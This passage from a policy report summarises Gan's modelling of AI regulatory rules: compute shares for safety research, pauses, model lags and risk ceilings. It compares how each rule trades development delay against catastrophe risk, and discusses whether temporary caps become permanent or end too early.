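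Without any safety research, the strongest model at the end of the 18 months would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes nearly three months even with all computing devoted to it, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

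Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, but one policy can if it is at least 69 percent as productive. Under that policy, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path a year late. Because computing has grown in the meantime, this path takes an eighth of the developer's chips instead of half, and the rest go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers also get no service for 30 months, or 13 percent less service over five years.

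Gan then compares six rules. Four come from the AI Futures Project: the minimum shares for customers and safety, the pause during which all computing goes to customers, the lag on new models, and the ceiling on risk. The other two are a minimum share for safety alone and a pause spent on safety research. The results closely fit the distinction between timing rules and conditional rules.

Rules that fix shares or dates delay development by the same amount however well safety research goes, so the danger depends on how that research turns out. The ceiling keeps the danger fixed by varying the delay. It was set to delay development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, but the delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

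He also tried the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares for customers and safety lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause spent on safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The ceiling lowered it by 74 points in the best case but raised it by 24 in the worst, while the lag lowered it by as much as 36 or raised it by as much as 12. The ceiling and the lag can raise the chance of catastrophe because they slow development mostly near the end, when the developer is already running dangerous models and spends longer with each one.

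Delay can be harmful even without any of that. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend more time at every level of danger. Gan assumes that the danger ends once the strongest model is finished, which makes getting there quickly look safer than it may be. He also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that regulators can measure the danger, though nobody can do that today.

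### Permanent delay or premature release

People who fear that a temporary limit will become permanent can point to whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set the limit on commercial catches at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season, and promised to reconsider by 1990. The limit was still zero almost 40 years later. Raising it takes a three-quarters vote, so a minority of members can keep it in place regardless of the scientific findings. Many people support this outcome for whales, but a company that accepted a "temporary" cap on similar terms would have reason to worry that the cap would never be lifted.

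Those who fear premature release can point to September 1961, when a moratorium collapsed before anything had replaced it. They can also cite the second model, in which a monthly risk ceiling that looks strict could allow a total chance of catastrophe as high as 77 percent over 30 months, even if a regulator kept to it every month.

A government can lift an unnecessary pause at any time, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once the weights are public. This favors waiting when the danger is catastrophic and the evidence is poor. Critics of delay can fairly reply that its losses are permanent too, since a patient who dies before AI finds a treatment does not benefit when the pause ends. But those losses build up month by month, so a government has time to notice them and change course, which it may not have in a catastrophe.

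That argument supports a long pause only if the time is useful. The biologists used seven months to agree on safeguards, while the gain-of-function pause took 38 months to produce a review procedure that a later government found inadequate. Finke proposes a fixed date with a required decision before it, which would at least force governments to explain how they had used the time.

Lifting the cap in steps would reduce both risks. Companies would get some larger training runs early, and governments could stop after any step that went badly. Steps would also limit the sudden speedup when the cap ends. In the second model, a developer that resumes after a pause moves faster than before because it has more chips. Gan warns that this could add to the danger if risk rises more than proportionally with speed. Steps only help if each is small enough that its results are tolerable, and nobody yet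 knows how much more capable a model becomes when the cap doubles.
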